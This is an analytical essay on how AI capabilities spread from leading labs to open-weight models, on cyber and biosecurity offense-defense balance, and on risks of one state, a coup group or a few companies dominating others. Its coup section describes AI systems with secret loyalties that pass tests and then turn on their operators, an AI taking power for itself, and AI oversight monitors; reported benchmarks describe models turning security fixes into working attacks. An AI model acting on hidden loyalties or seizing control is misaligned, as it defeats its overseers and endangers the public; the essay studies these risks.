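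A software fix does nothing until somebody installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organizations that lag behind in security. The large technology companies invest heavily in security, and some of the benefits reach their customers, but many of these customers also run their own software, which nobody else will fix. Investment in securing that software may stay so low that further investment by both sides favors the attacker. Software could therefore favor defenders at Apple and Google while favoring attackers at a small hospital.

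*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the chance that at least one attack gets through as attacks multiply. In this model, a small change in how quickly defenders detect intruders, relative to how quickly intruders get past each defense, can offset an exponential change in the number of attacks. The paper leaves open whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. But defenders can slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers also often have to move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

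Biology is less favorable to the defender than software is. Human bodies can't all be patched overnight, and defenders may never find all the dangerous agents, as they might find nearly all the flaws in a program. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that even a defender with better AI may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent that an attacker designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study which suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence, but the reasoning seems sound to the extent that defense means treating people after they fall ill.

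Defenders can also act much earlier. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard will be enough, and that governments should combine access restrictions, screening of the materials attackers need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Olvera's long chain of steps helps defenders, because at each physical step somebody may notice the attacker or refuse to sell to them. Screening for materials works even when the attacker has an open-weight model that no company can switch off.

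## How long can an advanced capability stay in few hands?

The models that did best in AISI's attack tests belong to companies that can refuse a request or close an account. Those results are relevant to wide access only if the same abilities later reach people whom nobody can cut off. The time this takes also affects how far wide access and concentrated control, the two states in premise 2, can coexist.

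### How capabilities spread

The slowest way for a capability to spread is through cheaper training. Chips do more calculations per dollar every year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to produce an equally good model. So some years after a capability first appears, developers who could not afford it at first can train a model that has it.

Open-weight release spreads a capability much faster. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets the result of the training at once, however much the training cost.

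A developer can also ask a rival's model a great many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. This requires only an ordinary customer's access, but the copy may miss whatever the original refuses to show.

A model's parameters are a very large file, and anyone who steals it can skip training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief doesn't have to publish what it steals, so theft may only add one more government to the few actors with the capability.

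Finally, researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that by then efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

### Why the leaders get there first

It is easy to assume that cheaper training helps small developers at the expense of large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that it helps both. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in compute, meaning the computing power for training. The hardware available at the time turns the money into a number of calculations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the algorithms turn the calculations into a model with performance *p*:

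*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. As a result, any given level of performance costs less each year (the "access effect"), and any given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). Suppose a capability requires a level of performance that nobody can yet afford. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then, the largest investor has more advanced capabilities.

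This implies that the leaders will usually be the first to have dangerous capabilities too, which would give them a chance to warn others and prepare defenses. But without rigorous testing, they may not notice some of these capabilities until after the public has the model. The leaders may also not be first when a capability needs only a small, specialized model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and that capability might never be confined to a few rich companies.

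The leaders' advantage also shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer now gains little by spending more on the task, and poorer ones catch up. If there is a similar limit on how much AI can help someone make a pathogen, the leaders could lose their advantage in that field while keeping it in others.

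### The falling cost of training

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year. To reach $1 million, the cost must fall a thousandfold, which takes ln(1,000)/ln(*r*) years. That is about 6.3 years if *r* is 3 and about 3.9 years if *r* is 6.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites yearly improvements of about 1.3 times in hardware and 3 times in algorithms, which together cut costs by a factor of 3.9. Older examples fit this fairly well. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, training a program to recognize images at a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. Mosaic claimed in 2022 to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

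*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares how much compute went into models that score about equally on a combined measure of capability. By this method, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method quite unreliable because it has so few data points. The last row of the table below combines this median with the hardware figure.

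| Yearly fall in cost | Time from $1 billion to $100 million | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 3.9 times | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 13 times | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |

With the extremes of 2 and 400, the time to reach $1 million ranges from about seven years to about one. These calculations also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of learning how to do the training, and they assume the trend continues.

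The middle column probably matters more in practice, because many companies and governments can spend $100 million. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model built for a South Korean government project. Its developers planned the main training for about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $3.4 million. Training large models is therefore no longer limited to the richest companies, although a model's size alone doesn't determine how capable it is.

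### How far behind are open models?

Measurements of open-weight models suggest that a capability that first cost $1 billion would spread beyond well-funded developers much sooner than falling training costs alone would allow. If others had to wait for those costs to fall, it would take years.

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The difference in scores averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

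The four-month figure is lenient toward open models. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a strictly higher estimated score would make the gap six months. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not prepare for, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

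AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, looks only at hacking. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. From these results, AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from most of 2025.

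DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this simulated network than the headline figure suggests. It performed worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly by not tuning its setup to them.

Other measurements give a similar range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a broader test of the DeepSeek model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a much smaller gap for GLM-5.2 on a popular index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures, including a cyber measurement of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

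| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's April 2026 test | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
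| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ too much to show whether the gap is growing. They show how long ago the best models first reached the level open models have now, but not how long open models will take to match today's best. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

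The gaps between leading models and their followers are too short for the standard estimates of efficiency gains to explain. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower on Epoch AI's index, though by Epoch AI's estimates it took about an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, an elevenfold saving should take over two years. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the saving may be smaller than it looks. If the saving is real, algorithms may be improving faster than the standard estimates, or Kimi K2.5's developers may have learned from rivals' outputs or trained the model with the public benchmarks in mind.

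### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its 2.8 trillion parameters late that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but outperforms the other models the company tested. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

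K3 is further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest US models, whose safeguards the testers switched off. One benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward using each one in an attack. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, but the best US models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder speculates that distillation may explain this weakness, which would make sense if the models K3 learned from refuse to write such attacks.

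On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI reported the first such success by a closed model in April, about three months earlier. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, though on a real network failed attempts might alert the defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

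Anyone can download K3, but running it takes many data-center chips. Most of the model comes in a compact format that uses four bits per parameter. At that size, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up at least 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of one NVIDIA H200 data-center chip. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes running a single copy on 32 H200s or on 16 of the newer GB200s. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a user running it on only 16 H200s. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips.

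There may be cheaper ways to run K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the model uses only 16 of its 896 parts, called experts, for each piece of text it processes, or about 104 billion parameters. A user's proposal, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, uses this to keep most of the model in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server. This would presumably be much slower, and the proposal does not prove that it works well. People can also pay someone else to run K3, because its license lets third parties host it on their own machines, according to TechInformed. A host could turn away a suspicious customer but could not stop that customer from going to another host or renting the chips directly.

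So a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could run K3, but most individuals could not run it at home. Smaller models are easier for individuals to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Having a model and using it at scale

Even a group that can run K3 may be able to run only one copy, while the owner of 32,000 H200s could run a thousand with NVIDIA's 32-chip setup. A million copies would take 16 million chips, even with the 16-chip setup. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so there could be many more simulated workers than copies, but the ratio between a large owner and a small one stays the same.

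Some uses of a model need far more computing power than others. One copy is enough to get instructions for making a virus, but attacking thousands of hospitals at once or automating a country's scientific research takes a great deal of computing power. Publishing a model's parameters therefore lets many people do something once, while only the owners of data centers can do it on a huge scale. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that this can also help defenders, because even when the leaders' models are hardly better than everyone else's, the leaders can run many more copies to detect and counter attacks.

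### What could keep capabilities with the few

The leaders' spending makes it harder to catch up. If a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency triples every year, the follower needs 4.2 years to match what the leader has now. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the largest investors had been doubling their spending every two years. If the leader doubles its spending at that rate and the follower's budget stays the same, the delay grows by nearly four months each year. The gap on Epoch AI's index has grown more slowly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. One likely reason is that the developers of the best open models are not small followers with fixed budgets.

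The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have still come within months of the leaders, though they might have been closer without the controls. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators attribute R1's low running costs partly to ingenuity under those restrictions. If so, the controls encouraged the same efficiency gains that help capabilities spread. Controls can do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies run, since better algorithms reduce the need for chips but do not remove it. They do not stop people elsewhere from downloading models that Chinese companies have published.

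A company may keep its lead longer if it reserves its best model for its own staff. Rivals would then have no outputs to train on and no product to measure themselves against, and all the gaps in the table would understate the company's lead. The company would still have to guard against theft and departing employees, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted strict security at the labs.

Wide access also depends on a few developers' decisions. The open models in the tests above come from three Chinese companies, and any of them could stop publishing. Alibaba, for example, published the parameters of many earlier Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the spring of 2026, as available only through the company's own service. If the leading open developers all did the same, wide access would have to wait for cheaper training or a leak, and the delay could grow from months to years.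 (Whether they should is part of the dispute over open weights, which a later section covers.)

### Rival futures or successive stages?

Most capabilities start with a few companies and then spread to many. Recently, this spread has taken between three months and a year for abilities that public tests measure, and perhaps longer for those that companies keep to themselves. Because the leading companies develop newer capabilities in the meantime, there can always be some capabilities that only a few companies have and others that are widely available.

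The few also include more than one company. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other on Epoch AI's index, while the best open models were about eight points behind the leader.

The danger of mass harm depends mainly on what widely available models can do, however far they trail the best ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind at hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. The danger of domination depends on how far ahead the few are and whether they could use a lead of months to stop everyone else from catching up. If they could, concentrated control might never give way to wide access, and the two would be alternative futures rather than successive stages.

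The formula in the first section assumed that the world would end up in only one of the two states. If a society passes through both, it has to survive both, so the chance of a bad outcome is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*) if the dangers are independent. With the same invented figures, 30% for domination and 20% for mass harm, that is 44%, higher than either danger alone. A shorter first stage lowers *d* because the few have less time to entrench themselves, but it raises *m* because defenders have less time to prepare. Six months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but not to replace the outdated software in every hospital.

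## Could those who control the most capable AI dominate everyone else?

The chance of domination, *d* in the formulas above, combines several different events. One state might use AI to dominate other states, a small group might use it to take over its own state, or the companies that own the best models might gain so much wealth and influence that nobody could take it away from them. Writers often give evidence for one of these and draw conclusions about another, although each can happen without the others. For example, a country could dominate the world while remaining a democracy at home, and a dictator could use AI to crush all opposition in a country that threatens nobody else.

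### One state over the others

To dominate everyone else, a government with the best AI has to use it to develop better weapons or plans, build the weapons, and train its armed forces to use them, all before rivals catch up. Its advantage then has to be so large that rivals can neither defend themselves nor retaliate. Aschenbrenner overlooks this last requirement when he draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

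Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions under which superintelligence could give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermine whatever now deters an attack, above all nuclear weapons. They oppose racing but grant both conditions for the sake of argument, because the case for racing depends on them.

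The leap has to be rapid because if AI strengthened armies gradually, other states could develop their own AI and stay roughly level. To see how much speed matters, suppose a single number measures how much useful work a country's AI can do. If that number doubles every *T* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's AI can do 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much work as the rival's. A six-month lead then gives the leader the following advantage.

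| Time for AI's output to double | Leader's output compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead matters little when progress is slow but a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Automating research would not necessarily increase the leader's relative advantage, though. If output in both countries doubles every three months, the country six months ahead always has four times the other's output. That ratio grows only if the doublings keep getting faster, because the leader reaches each faster doubling first.

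Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing imagine some level of capability that gives its holder power over anyone even one level below. They suggest that a leader may have to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. They also doubt that a leader could easily get that far ahead. More computing power and data may bring diminishing improvements, which would make it easier to catch up than to advance, and a follower can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, the usual estimate puts AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would protect them from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

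Katzke and Futerman accept that a leader could also win by pulling ahead gradually. They think this is less likely because rivals would notice in time to steal the technology or attack, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. The second reason is more convincing for ideas than for data centers, which each rival has to build for itself.

A very fast leap in AI could also leave no government dominating the others, if none of them controlled the AI. Both pairs of critics argue that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely. Researchers would have little time to check each new system before the next one replaced it.

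New military ideas also have to be turned into weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the think tank RAND. AI might find a brilliant way to use drone swarms, but people would still have to set up production and reorganize their forces, and the thousands of decisions involved would set different parts of the government against each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to historical research suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and they add that robotics has progressed fairly slowly. A leap in AI capabilities may therefore increase military power only gradually. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because the weapon is software.

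### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population, and 7% of the United States' population. Before nuclear weapons, a state like this would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion, because it can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. The United States has a far larger arsenal and economy, but it has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons program. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

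He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the stakes. On this view, the leader in AI might win disputes over things that matter little to its rivals, but it could not take away their independence.

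AI could change this if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Suppose there are 200 of these targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%, and on average two survive. To be 99% sure that none survives, the attacker would need a 99.995% chance against each target. The rival can make this harder with decoys or by hiding weapons in the ocean. Since nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

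The calculation does not cover a cyberattack that disables the rival's whole command system at once. Fearon argues that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can also separate their command systems from other networks more strictly than they do now.

Even a perfect missile shield would not protect a country from nuclear attack, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A government that expected its missiles to become useless could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past determined border guards. He makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, since a leader with that power could take over the rival's generals.

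Fearon gives strong reasons to doubt that a government could attack with confidence, but a reckless or badly advised leader might still try. He concedes that AI could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, if it disabled the enemy's communications and protected the attacker's own. He does not know whether this is realistic.

The argument also applies only to some countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and others rely on a nuclear-armed ally. The state with the best AI could dominate the remaining countries, even if it never gains a decisive strategic advantage over its nuclear-armed rivals. Much of what people fear from premise 4 would then happen without anyone ruling the world.

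### The atomic monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Yet during those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying food and coal into the city.

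The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty by the middle of 1948. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe while American bombers were attacking Soviet cities. After the Second World War, few Americans wanted to start another war. Spies also shortened the American nuclear monopoly by passing the secrets of the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied an American one.

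This history complicates the two conditions. Katzke and Futerman write that the racing argument requires superintelligence to resemble nuclear weapons by suddenly shifting the balance of power in a single development. The atomic bomb did bring such a shift, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent for it to overcome. But the United States still did not gain control of the world, partly because a large conventional army could also deter it. AI would have to overcome every way a rival can inflict unacceptable damage, of which nuclear weapons are only the most obvious.

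Someone who expects a decisive advantage from AI can reply that atomic bombs do not design better bombs or run the factories that make them, while AI might. Four years of AI improving itself could produce a much larger advantage than four years of slowly adding to a stockpile. The American government also chose not to use its nuclear monopoly for conquest, and another government might have chosen differently. We cannot tell from a single case how much of the outcome was due to choice and how much to weakness.

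The American nuclear monopoly casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading democracy could impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States supposedly did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused the American plan for controlling these weapons when the United States was at its most dominant. The treaty against their spread came in 1968, after five countries had them.

### A small group within a state

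Nuclear deterrence is the best reason to doubt that one state could dominate the others, but it does not protect citizens from their own government. North Koreans, for example, have no defense against the Kim family, even though the country's nuclear weapons protect the family from foreign armies. Fearon himself remarks that if AI gave its owners godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them.

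Citizens' main protection now is that a ruler needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could remove this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He would then no longer have to persuade anyone to join the coup, and the people he had replaced could not stop it by refusing to work.

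The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could have its engineers build systems that appear to serve their buyers but really serve him. For example, military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. If a secretly loyal system helped develop later models, it might give them the same loyalty, and finding the original culprit would no longer solve the problem.

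Finally, a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. They could use it to gather power until they could take over. This could happen even if foreign governments had AI just as good, as long as the legislature, the courts and other people in their own country had nothing comparable.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup from two other ways of seizing power. A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office. Replacing an army would take many capable robots, which nobody has yet. A leader who wants to monitor critics, search their tax records and prosecute them mainly needs software and enough police who will still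 obey. Elected leaders could therefore become a danger years before robot armies do.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay written in a personal capacity by someone who works at OpenAI and Harvard, warns of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". This would be a tax authority staffed by AI that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to pursue the government's opponents. The essay argues that current law did not anticipate such surveillance and automated decisions, and that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI. If the executive acts at the speed of AI and the courts do not, a leader might entrench himself before a judge could rule on the first complaint.

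All of this is a forecast, since nobody has carried out a coup with AI. The argument also depends on systems being reliable enough to replace people in tasks where one visible failure could ruin the plot. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who attempt such a coup have to trust their AI with enormous power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, which would make it much easier for a disobedient system to take power for itself. This makes the plot less attractive to a careful plotter, but a careless one could still go ahead and expose everyone else to that risk.

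### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, to search their models for secret loyalties, and to share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, to supervise AI companies more closely, and to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

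Whether buying from several suppliers helps depends on how much each one's systems can do alone. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each independently has a 5% chance of having sold systems with a secret loyalty. If a coup requires all three suppliers' systems to take part, the chance that all three are compromised is about 0.01% (and they would also have to be loyal to the same person). But if any one supplier's systems could take over by themselves, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%, nearly three times the risk from a single supplier. So a government that divides the work among suppliers must also ensure that no supplier controls enough weapons or networks to defeat the rest.

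Researchers disagree more sharply over whether the AI itself should refuse to help with a takeover. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. The OpenAI researcher predicts that relying on a model's character to prevent a takeover is "doomed to fail". A human official can go home, talk to a neighbor and read the news, while AI on a classified network may see too little to recognize that it is helping with a coup. Armed forces will also want AI that follows predictable rules, and will press for models that refuse less.

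He adds that he would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets whenever it believes the government is doing wrong. This is a good objection to AI that acts on its own judgment, but it has less force against AI that only declines orders. A model can refuse to help arrest members of parliament without having permission to leak anything. It could still lack the context to know when to refuse, since a plotter could split the plan into tasks that each look harmless.

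His alternative is to use AI for oversight. A government could let an AI monitor see far more classified material than a human inspector, because the monitor's memory can be erased afterward. Officials also can't hide misconduct from the monitor by burying it in documents. He would also give strong AI to the bodies that oversee the government, to journalists and to ordinary citizens. Monitoring probably works better than relying on a model's character when a plot is spread over many small tasks. But it works only if people act on what the monitor finds and the leader cannot switch it off.

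### Companies and the market for AI

A company could gain lasting power without a coup. The usual economic argument is that frontier AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer.

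The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* warns that the market could tip toward monopoly. It reports that the computing power used for leading models had grown 4.1 times a year over about 15 years, and that high-quality data and skilled researchers were becoming scarce. If hardware becomes 1.3 times cheaper each year, as in the estimates above, spending on computing has to grow about 3.2 times a year to sustain that growth. After three years, a developer that had spent $1 billion would have to spend about $31 billion. This is much faster than the doubling every two years that Pilz, Heim and Brown reported, so the result depends heavily on which trend continues. Very few companies could pay that much, but even a handful of them would not be a monopoly.

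Competition among AI companies has been fierce so far. Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, reports that the lead in model capability changed hands 14 times among four companies in the year to March 2026. He finds no obvious network effects, which would make a model more valuable to each user as others joined, and says no AI company has shown that it can turn its lead into faster progress. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and found that prices had fallen despite the high cost of entering the market.

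These figures are good evidence that nobody had a monopoly in early 2026, but weaker evidence against a powerful few. Only four companies keep overtaking one another, and the OECD's count includes many developers that could not train a leading model. Naam's count leaves out any models that companies keep for themselves.

Automated research could also undermine Naam's argument. Today a company with a slightly better model has no clear way to use it to build the next one much sooner. If AI did most of the research, the company with the best model and the most computing power would also be able to do the most and best research. Naam thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely and rivals will keep catching up, which would make a single dominant company improbable. If he is wrong, past competition is a poor guide, because a leader would have an advantage no earlier leader had.

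A company may also gain power at some other point in the supply chain. *Up the Stack* describes leading models as largely similar and easy to switch between, which keeps prices down, but it warns that AI companies may avoid this by locking in their business customers. A firm that has built its records and daily work around one company's agents would find it expensive to leave, even if another model were better. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies are already using their market power to dominate AI. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that favors its own models over those of competitors that rent its servers. In each case, a few companies could decide who can reach customers or run a model at scale, even if there were dozens of good models.

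Economic power of this kind is serious, but it falls short of domination as long as governments can tax companies, regulate them or break them up. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes this view of the fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. It predicts that voters in a working democracy will demand help if AI causes widespread hardship, and notes that neither major American party has many principled believers in a completely free market. It is less confident that democracy will survive. Companies that can buy political influence, or that supply the AI the government runs on, could weaken the institutions meant to restrain them. So the danger from companies depends a good deal on the danger of a takeover within the state.

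### How bad would rule by a few be?

Some people accept that a few might rule but doubt that it would be terrible. They argue that if the rulers were rich enough, a little altruism would be enough to provide for everyone. The world now produces roughly $14,000 per person each year. If AI increased output a hundredfold and the rulers shared out just 1% of it equally, everyone would receive about $14,000 a year, which is more than most people have today. At a thousandfold, everyone would receive about $140,000. Only a few of the rulers would have to care about other people, since even a minority could pay for everyone.

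A bolder version is that secure power would make rulers kinder. Dictators are often cruel because they fear being overthrown and killed. A ruler whose AI removed that fear would have less reason to terrorize anyone, and could ask the AI for honest advice and become wiser over time. No ruler has ever been that secure, so there is no direct evidence either way.

The available historical evidence is discouraging. King Leopold II of Belgium treated people very differently depending on whether they could hold him to account. He was a constitutional monarch at home, but he ruled the Congo Free State absolutely, and his regime there subjected people to forced labor and atrocities. Optimists can reply that Leopold wanted rubber and that rulers with AI would not need anyone's labor, but people are not obviously safer when a ruler has no use for them. Modern governments need healthy, educated people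 to pay taxes and serve in armies, and AI would remove that reason to look after them.

Rulers may also want things other than wealth. One who cared about everyone's welfare might still force his religion or ideology on them for their own good. A ruler may also prefer AI that flatters him to AI that gives honest advice, which would leave nobody to tell him he was wrong. If several rulers were competing for military power, those who spent the most on their subjects might fall behind, so even 1% could seem expensive.

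Part of the dispute is about values rather than predictions. The OpenAI researcher writes that a future under a small unelected group would not be good even if people were materially well off. Katzke and Futerman similarly appeal to the republican tradition, in which the aim is to limit power rather than to find a kind master. If no effective limits on superintelligence are possible, they say, the best remaining outcome may be "enlightened despotism". That could satisfy someone who cares only about health and income, but not someone who thinks people should govern themselves, however generous the despot was.

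Even on the optimists' assumptions, much depends on what happens over time. Suppose each year there is a 2% chance that the rulers permanently guarantee everyone a good life, and a 1% chance that they or their successors become permanently cruel. In the long run, the chance of the good outcome is 2/(2 + 1), or two in three, which leaves a one-in-three chance of permanent cruelty. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how a mild tendency toward kindness would still leave a large risk if cruelty could become permanent. In a democracy, by contrast, people can usually recover from a bad government by voting it out.

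The optimists therefore need the rulers to commit themselves early, for instance by building AI that would protect everyone's income and rights regardless of what its owners ordered later. This guarantee would last only as long as the rulers wanted it to unless they could no longer rewrite the AI, in which case they would have given up some of the power that the guarantee was meant to make tolerable.

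## Does guarding against one danger bring on the other?

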